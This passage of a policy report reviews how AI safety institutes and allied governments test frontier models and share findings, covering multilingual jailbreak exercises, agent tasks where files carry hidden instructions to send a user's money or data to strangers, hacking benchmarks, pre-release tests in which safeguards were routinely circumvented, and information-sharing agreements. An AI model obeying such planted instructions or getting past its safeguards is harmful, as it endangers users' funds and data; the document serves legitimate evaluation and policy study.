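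In Japan's own run, jailbreaks against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. This agrees with Singapore's finding that safeguards were weaker in Japanese. But Japan used an automated marker to count successful attacks, whereas the main results used people's ratings of whether an answer was acceptable, so the difference between Japan's figures and the main results does not measure how far the laboratories diverged.

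The human reviewers were another source of disagreement. In one case, a model gave much the same description of ways to disable copyright protection in French and English. The English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to be useful, while the French reviewer thought it gave usable instructions. In Korea, reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Canada's institute, which covered Cantonese, found that some prompts no longer tested anything under Canadian law. One involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

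Such cases were a minority, as over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote. The rest are still a problem for a government that receives only a score from abroad, because it cannot tell which kind of mismatch affected the score.

During the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither verdict, such as gibberish. Afterwards they recommended rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally, running every test more than once, and trying several judges. Japan's institute noticed that the human reviewers could see which model wrote an answer and how the AI judge had rated it, and suggested hiding both.

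*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the exercise "extractive collaboration" from Kenya's point of view. Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test, and had no documented right to do so. This is a fair description of who made the decisions, but "extractive" is a little harsh because the network published the results and the prompts, and Kenya had a larger role in the next exercise.

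### Testing agents

The network published the results of its third exercise on 17 July 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. This time the institutes tested agents, in two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on hacking.

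The fraud and leakage strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Other requests were innocent but risky, such as sending a document to someone who shared a name with another person in the address book. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data moved.

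Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on fraud and the tools for them. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes graded the results in their own languages. Two additional models served as judges.

The larger agent handled about 46% of the tasks safely on average, with a range from 33% to 57% across languages, and the smaller one about 23%. These figures somewhat overstate the danger because, on the risky-but-innocent tasks, an agent that failed to operate a tool got the same "fail" as one that leaked a password. Such technical failures were common. In English, agents failed to carry out around 30% of the innocent tasks.

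Judging agents was also harder than judging chat answers. One AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless.

The organisers had acted on several lessons from February. They used two judges instead of one and, as Japan had asked, kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' sheet. Reviewers now also recorded whether an agent invented facts or contradicted itself, which helped separate dangerous behaviour from incompetence. The new difficulty was translating computer code. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool stopped working and the agent failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

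France and South Korea ran their own variations. The judges had to decide whether each task was malicious before marking it, although the organisers already knew the answer. France wrote a version of the judge's instructions that omitted this step and tried it on a different model. South Korea varied the models' size and *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. Larger models were generally safer, but temperature made no significant difference in this strand.

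### What the hacking tests showed about repeatability

For the hacking strand, the UK's institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two public benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and InterCode has 79 easier ones. The three institutes first ran a common baseline with ten attempts per puzzle to make sure their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis.

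The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than anything else. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference. A higher temperature lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's, probably because other settings limited Model F's randomness. Doubling Model E's text allowance barely changed its success rate, even though it had often run out of text on the hard puzzles (in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench).

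The most important result for comparing laboratories was that the same model often solved a puzzle in one attempt and failed it in another. On InterCode, this happened on 45 of the 79 puzzles for Model F and 39 for Model E. If Australia and the UK had each tried every puzzle once, they could have disagreed about many of them even with identical models, prompts and settings. Five attempts removed most of the avoidable uncertainty, and ten added little more.

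The final statistical analysis included the puzzle, the model, the text limit, the tools, the prompts and the temperature as variables, but not the institute that ran the test. The exercise therefore shows quite well which settings can make two institutes' results differ, but gives less evidence of how much they did differ.

The American institute did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the hacking puzzles ran on its public version of Cybench. Its absence is a considerable gap because most leading frontier developers are American.

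### The guidance of 2026

After July 2025 the network turned from joint tests to written guidance. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting, set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. They include stating a test's purpose in advance, describing the method well enough for others to repeat it, and giving estimates of uncertainty. Most testers would already have accepted these points. The questions on which members had not agreed are more revealing, and include what information evaluators should and should not share.

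The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), published under the initials of the network's new name. The guide is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. It recommends that testers set aside a portion of the questions, typically 20 to 30%, adjust their prompts on the others, and use the reserved portion only for the final score. Otherwise they will tune the prompts to the questions and overestimate the model. It also recommends checking an AI judge against human reviewers, which the network had learned to do after difficulties of its own.

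The guide covers only tests in which a model's answers are scored automatically. It leaves out the interpretation of results, attempts to break through safeguards, most issues specific to agents, and *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do.

Members answered some of the open questions individually. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation and industry ministry (ISED), Canada's institute recommends openness by default but distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result. Developers may need to know the exact weakness. Trusted bodies can receive sensitive details "under appropriate controls", and the post names the network's members as examples of institutions that could securely receive a working jailbreak from an evaluator. It also suggests that they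 could hold secret test questions that no developer has been able to train on.

This is the clearest proposal from any member for exchanging sensitive material through the network, but the post does not describe an exchange that has taken place. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reports on the Seoul meeting, says the members will next work on further guidance, especially on agents, but does not mention a fourth joint test.

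### Whether anything confidential crossed a border

The second exercise used two models that anybody could download, and the network put its translated prompts online, so a university with enough computers could have repeated the exercise without contacting a government. The same applies to the hacking strand of the third exercise, which used open models and public puzzles.

The fraud and leakage strand is a partial exception. Its smaller agent was an open-weight model, but the larger one, known only as Model A, was closed, and so was one of the judges. Closed models can still be available to the public, as most commercial chatbots are. Model A was probably a released product, since the report cites its developer's statement that it is multilingual. The ten fraud tasks from Kenya were new, but they were written for a shared exercise and went to all the participants.

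The institutes shared some unpublished information with one another. In the second exercise, the reviewers could see which model had written each answer, while the public report names the two models but doesn't match them to their scores. The institutes therefore trusted one another with a detail that could embarrass a developer, though it was not very sensitive, because an outsider could work it out by rerunning the tests.

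The exercises did not require a government to reveal a confidential result about an unreleased model, or a developer to let one country pass the developer's secrets to another. The table compares the exercises with the Seoul Statement.

| | Seoul Statement of Intent | Second and third joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| What is shared? | Information about models; evaluations and datasets | Translated prompts, models' answers, reviewers' ratings, methods |
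| What triggers sharing? | Nothing | A test that the members have planned together |
| By when? | No deadline | The timetable of the exercise |
| Between whom? | The signatories | The participating institutes, then the public |
| Under what protection? | "As appropriate" | Public reports do not link scores to named models |
| Who checks? | Nobody, though signatories intend to "report progress" | Reviewers check the AI judges; Japan and Australia repeated part of the second test |

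The joint tests established who checks better than the Statement did. But they took place because the members had planned them in advance, and a dangerous result or a serious incident can occur at any time.

### Methods first, or the hard part avoided

The network's record makes sense if members need common methods before they exchange results. Suppose Japan tells Kenya that a new model resists 60% of jailbreaks, and Kenya's own tests found that an older model resists 50%. Kenya can't tell which model is safer without knowing how Japan got its figure, because the joint tests showed that an AI judge can miss half of the bad answers, that translation changes the result, and that a model may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on another.

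It was also sensible to practise on harmless material, because leaked answers from Gemma 2 would do less damage than leaked instructions for making a pathogen. Before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, recommended work that was urgent, suited the institutes' skills and gained from collaboration, such as common standards. The joint tests meet the last two conditions well. They covered ten languages, more than any one institute could have covered properly.

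The less flattering view is that the network chose subjects on which no member had to give anything up. The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models together under a separate arrangement, without waiting for ten members to agree on a method. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposed that the two institutes share some categories of information with the network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. A year later, the network still listed what to share as an open question. Its guide left out safeguard testing and uplift studies, the tests most likely to produce results that another government would need to know quickly.

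Both views explain part of the record. The need for common methods is a good reason for the network's work up to the middle of 2025, which uncovered real disagreements. It is a weaker reason for the lack of any visible arrangement for urgent warnings since then, because a warning does not usually depend on comparable scores. If Canada's institute finds a prompt that makes a popular model explain how to produce a nerve agent, Kenya's institute can test the same prompt itself. To share it, the two need a secure channel and officials with permission to use it, and neither the network's guide nor its list of agreed practices provides for either.

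## Agreements between allied governments

Britain and the United States agreed to exchange information about AI models in April 2024, seven months before the institutes' network began. Under that agreement, their institutes have tested unreleased models together and published the results, which the network has not done. Britain has since made similar agreements with Canada and Australia. All four countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, along with New Zealand, so they already have ways of exchanging secrets.

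### The memorandum between Britain and the United States

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its key elements. The two institutes "intend to":

- develop a shared approach to testing models, including the methods and infrastructure;
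- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information "across the breadth of their activities".

The clause on information is broader than anything in the summit declarations. It covers test results, test questions and newly found weaknesses, without requiring a further agreement on each. But sharing must be "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts can limit sharing because both institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and developers can attach conditions to that access.

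The two governments described the deal to the public in slightly different ways. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised an exchange of "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. UK AISI said the agreement also covered sharing access to models, which would be more useful than sharing results because an institute with access can run its own tests. But neither the official summary nor Donelan's statement to Parliament, printed in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), mentions model access.

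The summary sets no trigger or deadline for sharing information. An institute that found a dangerous capability could call its partner the same afternoon or mention it at their next scheduled meeting, and either would be consistent with the memorandum.

The first known exchange came within three months. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the model that Anthropic released in June 2024, quotes the company's statement that the British institute tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with the American one. The quoted passage does not show how detailed those results were. The post also raises the suspicion that the British testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That is a guess based on what Anthropic left out, but the concern is sound, because if the testers could not get past the model's refusals, a reassuring result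 would mislead both governments.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release

The institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each developer their findings before release and published their reports four weeks after Sonnet's release and thirteen days after o1's.

The joint evaluation consisted of "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Each institute had its own access to the model and its own tasks, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two bodies were then called, staff first ran a small development set of tasks and read through the results to find faults in the set-up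 that might have held the model back. They corrected the prompts and the test environment, ran the full set, and reviewed the results. They also ran models that were already on sale, so that readers could see whether the new one added much to what the public could already get.

The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
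|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level, mostly from a private set | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human improvement | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model was a large step beyond its rivals. o1 made the clearest gain on the American hacking puzzles, where it solved three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. A puzzle counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. On single attempts, o1 averaged a 35% success rate, against 30% for the best comparison model.

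In biology, the American institute found that Sonnet did worse than human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, but could beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. The institutes also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most cases, and the British institute, which also used its own methods, routinely got around them. The o1 exercise did not cover safeguards.

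In both reports, the institutes cautioned that they had limited time for testing and that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release. The o1 they tested was an early version that had trouble using tools, so they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. A better-tuned version might have scored higher.

Two public accounts also disagree about one of o1's scores. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives its score on the British apprentice-level tasks as 36%, ten points behind the best comparison model. The technical report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives 46%, level with that model. The technical report is more detailed and probably right. A government that read only NIST's summary would have underestimated o1's hacking ability.

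Comparing the two reports raises a harder problem. The best comparison model scored 58% on the British reasoning tests in December. The highest score in November was Sonnet's 47%, even though the November list included every comparison model used in December. Either the British institute changed its tests or agent software between the reports, or it did not run its strongest comparison model in November. The institutes' network later documented how much such details affect scores, and they may have changed the British institute's own figures within a month.

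In both exercises, the British institute tested for biological risks but did not publish its findings "at this time". The American testers may well have seen them, since the two teams interpreted findings together, but the reports do not confirm this. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American side with the hacking tests, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Agencies that did not sign the memorandum can therefore see a foreign institute's work through a joint test.

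### Whether companies had to consent

The published parts of the memorandum do not require a company's consent before one institute shares results with the other. But because the memorandum refers to contracts, a developer could impose this requirement in its own agreement with an institute. The memorandum would then commit the institute to respecting the requirement, although that commitment is not binding.

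The known details of the contracts suggest that developers accepted some sharing from the start. When the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it announced that it would give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with its British partner. Both institutes planned further tests of released models "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies", which again leaves the decision with the companies. Developers' consent to sharing was hardly in question for the joint tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the Sonnet exercise as part of the company's own effort to work with outside experts, so Anthropic clearly knew that both governments were involved.

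The June 2024 exchange is the better test of a consent rule, because only the British institute had tested the model and the American institute had not yet signed its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic reported the exchange in its model card, so it presumably had no strong objection, but it is not known whether anyone asked its permission.

Whether an institute needed a developer's consent to share information with an ally most likely depended on each contract, not on a general rule. This suits the institutes while their relations with developers are good. A contract that let a developer block an urgent warning to an ally would be seriously flawed, but outsiders cannot check whether any contract allows this because the published documents do not reproduce the contracts.

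### Joint work since 2024

Posts on UK AISI's website show no joint pre-release test with its US counterpart after the one on o1. Its spring 2026 posts on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 describe British evaluations. The two institutes may still have shared findings on these models, but they stopped presenting pre-release results together.

In 2025 the American institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with the British one to find weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and NIST reported that both companies improved their security as a result. This is a better use of the partnership than producing another table of scores, because information about a flaw that lets an attacker take over an AI agent is threat intelligence in the strict sense, and in this case it went to the people who could repair the flaw. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)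 describes the company's agreements with governments as voluntary.

In July 2026 the institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared when the model was already available as a service but before Moonshot had released its weights. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it a way in, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. In another set of 41 tasks it achieved no full exploits, while leading American models achieved 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The simulated network had no defenders, so the one success shows a danger to small and poorly protected organisations more than to well-run ones.

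Of the joint work, the Kimi K3 assessment looks most like a warning. It came out within days of the model's launch, while companies could still prepare for the release of the weights. Kimi K3 was also an easy model to assess and report on. It was on public sale, so the institutes probably needed no special contract with Moonshot, and neither government had reason to protect a Chinese developer from embarrassment.

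Access to American models has been less reliable. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly did not let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the company had never left the institute out before. The British government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident during the institute's testing of Mythos 5. It adds that the British had tested that model even though its release was limited to selected American organisations, and finds no explanation for the change.

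Whatever the reason, the memorandum gave Britain no remedy. If the American institute did test Mythos 5.1, it could share its results with Britain only as far as its contract with Anthropic allowed. An ally that loses its own access then needs the company's consent both for the American institute to test the model and for it to share the results.

### Memoranda with Canada and Australia

Britain and Canada announced their partnership in May 2024. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence* commits them to create "pathways" for sharing expertise on testing, to arrange secondments and to share computing power. Britain would give the new Canadian institute part of its priority access to a national computing facility for joint research. The two governments promised to exchange information regularly only about their work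 on standards. This modest start is understandable, because Canada had not yet given details of its institute. The ministers also planned to work towards a memorandum.

The partnership continued with little visible change. In December 2025 the two governments agreed to keep collaborating through their institutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025). The October 2026 renewal goes further. In the text printed by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the governments promise to work together on AI security standards and to hold regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They may also coordinate evaluations. They say they "will enhance" their information-sharing arrangements, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

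Ministers signed Britain's memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: to share information on emerging capabilities, risks and good testing practice, to do joint research, and to support the institutes' network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes will share research findings and that the agreement will make staff exchanges possible. Australia's institute was still being set up, so at first most of the information would presumably come from the British institute.

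Neither government's account of that memorandum covers confidentiality. A related agreement, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has published in full, shows what such a clause can look like. The participants may exchange information on AI risks, tools and evaluations. Each is expected to treat what it receives as confidential, subject to its own laws, and to try to give reasonable notice before disclosing it to anyone else. They are to name contact points within 30 days and agree a work plan within 180. Either can leave with six months' notice, and the text creates no legal obligations.

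The Australia–Canada memorandum does not authorise the sharing of information that either government has classified, and the participants do not intend it to cover information about identifiable people. For example, if the Australian institute learned who was using a chatbot to plan attacks on a power company, it might be able to share the method of attack with Canada under the memorandum, as long as neither government had classified it. Sharing the person's name would require another arrangement, such as one between the police forces.

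| | US–UK memorandum, 2024 | UK–Australia memorandum, 2026 | UK–Canada renewal, 2026 | Australia–Canada memorandum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared? | Information from all the institutes' work | Capabilities, risks, testing practice, research findings | Capabilities, risks, evaluation methods, "sensitive reporting" | Technologies, risks, methods, tools, evaluations |
| What triggers sharing? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
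| By when? | No deadline | No deadline | "Regular" exchanges, no interval given | No deadline for information |
| Between whom? | The two institutes | The two institutes | The two governments | The two departments and their institutes |
| Under what protection? | National laws and contracts | None in the published accounts | Five Eyes channels for sensitive material | Confidentiality clause; classified and personal information excluded |
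| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody; the two consult over disputes |

The entries for the two British memoranda are based on official summaries, so the full texts may contain more. But none of the governments has publicized a duty to warn, and they would have had good reason to if one existed.

Britain has continued to add partners. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in April 2026 that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She also said many countries wanted to learn from its institute's test of Claude Mythos. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* describes a joint statement the two countries issued two months later on research, testing and standards. Germany has no seat of its own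 in the institutes' network, so the statement gives it a direct link with Britain that the network does not.

### What Five Eyes channels can carry

Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way* dates the Five Eyes pact to 1946. The alliance centres on signals intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications and help protect their own governments' systems. The "appropriate" channels in the UK–Canada renewal are presumably the secure networks, liaison staff and handling rules that these agencies already use with one another, though the renewal does not define them.

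"Sensitive reporting" is also undefined. Intelligence officers use "reporting" to mean the intelligence they pass to government readers. If the phrase has only that meaning here, it does not cover an incident report from a company.

Members of an alliance like this can share secrets because the recipients have security clearances, their computers meet agreed security standards, and each country understands what the others' classification markings require. By long custom in intelligence work, the recipient also needs the sender's permission before passing anything on. Under the Australia–Canada memorandum, the recipient need only try to give notice, a difference that matters greatly to an agency that fears exposing a source.

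British intelligence might, for example, intercept messages in which a foreign hacking group describes a new way to make a popular model write attack software. If the British institute sent the method to its Australian partner in an ordinary email, and the email leaked, the group might realise that someone was reading its messages. The intelligence agencies can send the same facts to Australia while disguising their origin or revealing it to only a few readers. The contractual limit on the institutes would probably not apply either, since the information did not come from a developer.

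The institutes' network was not designed to share classified intelligence. Six of its ten members are outside the alliance, and its joint exercises led to public reports. With suitable controls, it might one day share unclassified jailbreaks, as Canada's institute has proposed, but it could hardly handle intercepted messages.

The alliance's channels reach only five countries. If the hackers in the example were planning to attack a bank in Nairobi, the Kenyan government would hear of it only if the British agreed to release a version of the intelligence to Kenya. The intelligence agency must also get the information to people who understand AI models. Some such links exist, such as the NSA's help with o1 and the British institute's work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but the developer's own engineers often lack the necessary security clearance.

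Outsiders cannot know how much AI threat intelligence allied governments share through classified channels, because these exchanges leave no public record. The lack of known examples therefore does not show whether the channels work, or whether they fill the gap left by the public agreements.

### Threat intelligence turned into advice

Intelligence agencies publish some of what they know after removing the parts that could expose a source. In November 2023 the British and American cyber security agencies, together with agencies from 16 other countries, published guidelines for developing AI systems securely. The guidelines were voluntary and covered an AI system's life from design to operation. Eighteen countries could sign them because general advice on protecting a model reveals very little about who is attacking it.

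The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a more urgent statement on 22 June 2026 (date from Digital Policy Alert, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks*, 2026). Five of its six signatories work within signals intelligence agencies. The signatories expect that within months, frontier AI will exceed what industry is prepared for. They tell company leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach.

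The agencies admit that "these actions are not new". The timing is new, but readers have to take it on trust because the agencies name no attacker, model or incident. Their forecast may rest on secret intelligence, on the institutes' published tests or on both. A hospital's head of computing can still use the advice without a security clearance, but she cannot judge whether the danger justifies taking an old patient-record system offline this month instead of next year. The advice would not help a specialist recognise an attack in progress.

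The statement also describes the partnership as "deep and transparent", presumably meaning transparent among its members, and calls the partnership's sharing of threat information critical to collective security.

### Ministers' meetings in 2026

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on 18 September 2026 to strengthen international cooperation on AI safety. The text of the UK–Canada renewal mentions the meeting only briefly and doesn't list the attendees or any decisions. The meeting may have helped prepare the October renewal, but the only evidence for this is the timing. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration under an American initiative called Pax Silica. The declaration mainly concerns the security of AI supply chains, according to Anews.

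The security ministers of the Five Eyes countries included the national security risks of AI in the *Five Country Ministerial 2024 Communique* (2024), published by the UK government. When they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, they shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary AI crisis, and agreed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026).

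Such a list could provide a trigger for warnings, as the Seoul thresholds might have done, for instance when a model proves able to break into a defended network without human help. The five governments already have channels for sending these warnings. But the ministers did not publish a list or promise to warn one another about a model that would be on it.

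## The G7 and OECD reporting formats and the Council of Europe treaty

In the agreements described so far, governments mostly promise to share what they know, but AI companies usually know it first. In 2023 the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for these companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy, then wrote a long, detailed questionnaire about how companies apply the code, though no company has to fill it in. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, instead adopted a treaty that obliges governments to exchange information about AI but barely specifies what information.

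### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That October, it issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which offers "voluntary guidance" in 11 actions. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide to the documents by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists the subjects, which include finding risks, security controls and the labelling of AI-generated content.

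The fourth action covers sharing information and reporting incidents. Developers should share evaluation reports, what they know about safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to get round their safeguards. For example, the action would cover a case in which a developer caught forty accounts using the same trick to obtain ransomware. The list includes both evaluation data and threat intelligence, and it is more specific than anything in the summit declarations.

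The code is much vaguer about recipients. It names other developers, governments, civil society, researchers and the public, and lets the company decide what to share with each "as appropriate". A working jailbreak should reach other developers quickly and the public only after a fix, if at all, but the code doesn't draw that distinction. It sets no deadline for reports and specifies no event that triggers one. It calls for protecting intellectual property in reports but doesn't address the fear that a frank account of an incident will be used in court.

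### The questionnaire

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento committed to monitoring how companies apply the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that they asked the OECD to work out how to do this. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, launched the questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

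The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, by the count of Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains the full list. On incidents, a company had to state:

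- whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks;
- whether outsiders can report incidents and weaknesses to it, and whether it rewards them for doing so;
- whether it keeps records of how it dealt with reported incidents;
- how it shares information about weaknesses, incidents, emerging risks and misuse;
- whether it tells "relevant other stakeholders" about incidents, and whether it reports them publicly.

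Another question was how the company shares the results of its risk evaluations. All of these questions are about a company's usual practices, so a developer whose agent had wiped a hospital's files the week before could have answered every one truthfully without mentioning the incident.

Comparing companies' practices is a reasonable aim, since a bank choosing between two AI suppliers may want to know which one runs a reporting line for outsiders. But the questionnaire cannot also be used to share warnings, because the OECD publishes every answer in full and forbids companies to include confidential or otherwise sensitive information, which excludes most recent threat intelligence.

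### What companies answer

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is fairly representative. The company answered "yes", without elaborating, when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. It said it tells others about incidents "when appropriate" by contacting customers, partners or researchers, making legally required disclosures, posting publicly about incidents with a broader impact, and sharing information through voluntary projects. It also said it balances transparency against security and confidentiality when deciding how much to disclose.

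The answer shows which channels exist, but not how many incidents there were, what makes disclosure appropriate, how long it takes, or which governments are told. OpenAI links to its separate reports on misuse, which include cases involving state-affiliated hackers. Anthropic publishes similar reports, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists two from that year that describe real cases and how they were detected. So companies publish some threat intelligence, but they choose when to publish it and what to include.

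Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025 and found that OpenAI's vagueness was typical. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links, sometimes in place of an answer. The first answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, begins "Please see". The reports rarely contained figures such as error rates, and most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

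The study also found that companies under intense public scrutiny, which have the resources to write more, may give less detail because they point readers to documents they already manage. It attributes the lack of detail partly to the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies answered accordingly.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. It has 31 numbered questions, and tick boxes replace many of the earlier open questions. A company first indicates whether it receives reports of risks, incidents and weaknesses, shares them, or does both. It then marks whether each of twelve groups, including public authorities, industry partners and researchers, has access to its "reporting mechanisms" all the time or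 only when relevant. The company also reports what type of information it shares and whether any member of the network of AI safety institutes took part in its testing.

This partly addresses the complaint that nobody could compare the answers, because a researcher can now count how many developers say they have a standing arrangement with public authorities. The count would still be hard to interpret, since a tick beside "public authorities" could mean that the company sends reports to a regulator or only that a regulator may use the company's public web form. Companies can explain in a later box how they decide who gets access, and a careful answer would show which is meant, but that question is open-ended, so the answers may again be hard to compare.

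### Who has reported, and who is missing

By the end of November 2026 the OECD's register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 published since the start of October 2026. Several organisations had reported in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google probably had too. Two American entries in the register no longer show the organisation's name, and the OECD (2025) lists Google among the companies whose first-round answers it analysed. Amazon reported in October 2025 but had not reported again.

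Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral are absent from the register. Mistral was one of the 55 organisations that the OECD (2026) listed in May as having pledged to use the new form, but only about 20 of them had a new report in the register six months later. Chinese developers are absent because they are not eligible. A company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions.

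The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing a report takes roughly three to four hours. A large company's lawyers will take longer, but the effort can hardly explain why Meta and xAI did not take part. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped shape the questionnaire had submitted a report.

Most of the growth has come from smaller organisations. Ten of the 35 reports from late 2026 are from France, which held the G7 presidency and previously had no reports in the register, and a preparatory school in South Korea has now reported twice. The OECD (2026) wanted this and designed the new version with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. Reporting may well spread good habits among firms that build on other companies' models. But a government that wants to know what the most capable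 models can do would learn very little from another forty small firms, and more from a single report by xAI.

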